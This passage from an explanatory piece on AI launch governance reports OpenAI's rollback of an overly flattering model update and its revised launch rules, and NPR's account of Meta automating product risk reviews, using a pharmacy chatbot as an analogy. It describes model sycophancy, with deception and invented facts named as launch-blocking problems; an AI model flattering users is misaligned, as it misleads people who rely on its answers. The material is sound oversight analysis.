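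In hazard log terms, flattery was a known hazard with no test and no pass mark. The user trial was also especially weak evidence because people often enjoy being flattered, so a more flattering version could score higher. The pharmacy would have the same problem if it judged dosing answers by customer satisfaction, since a parent may prefer a confident wrong dose to a suggestion to call a pharmacist.

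OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions on 27 April and the next day began restoring the previous version, a process that took about 24 hours. It then changed its launch rules so that problems with a model's behaviour, including its personality, reliability and tendency to deceive or invent facts, can block a launch even if the evidence is only qualitative and the user trial looks good. OpenAI also promised to develop tests for flattery, give hands-on testing more weight, and let some users volunteer to try models before release. It hadn't announced the April update in advance because it expected the change to be subtle, and it promised to announce even subtle changes in future.

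If any tester could block a launch indefinitely, a company might never release anything. The pharmacy could instead let any pharmacist on the test team delay the launch for a week by describing a problem in writing. The team would use the week to design a test for the problem. If it couldn't, the chief pharmacist would decide whether to launch and would record the reasons.

### Automated reviews at Meta

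A tester's unease can affect a launch only if a person reviews the product. In May 2025, Bobby Allyn and Shannon Bond of NPR, the American public broadcaster, used internal documents and interviews with current and former employees to report in *Meta plans to replace humans with AI to assess privacy and societal risks* that Meta planned to automate up to 90% of its product risk assessments. Under the old process, human assessors had to approve changes to products such as Instagram and WhatsApp before they reached users.

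Under the new process, a product team would fill in a questionnaire and usually receive an instant decision, with a list of risks and requirements. The team would then confirm that it had met the requirements before launch. People would still review some projects, but no longer by default. Former employees told NPR that product teams aren't experts in privacy and that their success depends mainly on launching quickly.

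Meta replied that it was automating only low-risk decisions, that people would still assess new and complex issues, and that it audited automated decisions on projects no person had reviewed. NPR reported that the documents also showed Meta considering automation in sensitive areas, including AI safety, risks to young people, violent content and falsehoods. Both accounts could be accurate, because a company can automate the simpler decisions within a sensitive area. Whether they are depends on how Meta sorts its decisions, which neither Meta nor NPR explained in enough detail to judge.

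A company could reasonably automate some reviews. Large companies make thousands of small changes, and a reviewer who has just read a hundred changes to button colours may pay less attention to the next change, which might matter. Software also applies the same rule each time, but it relies on the product team's answers. If the pharmacy's team answered that its chatbot "provides general information", the software might approve it as low-risk without anyone considering a child's dose.

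Audits have to be large to detect rare misclassifications. Suppose a company automates 900 reviews a year and misclassifies 1% of them, so nine dangerous changes go out without human review. If auditors recheck 50 of the 900 at random, they have only about a 40% chance of finding even one of the nine. They would do better to recheck more of the projects in which a small error could do serious harm, such as those involving children or health, and to have someone outside the product team fill in the questionnaire again.
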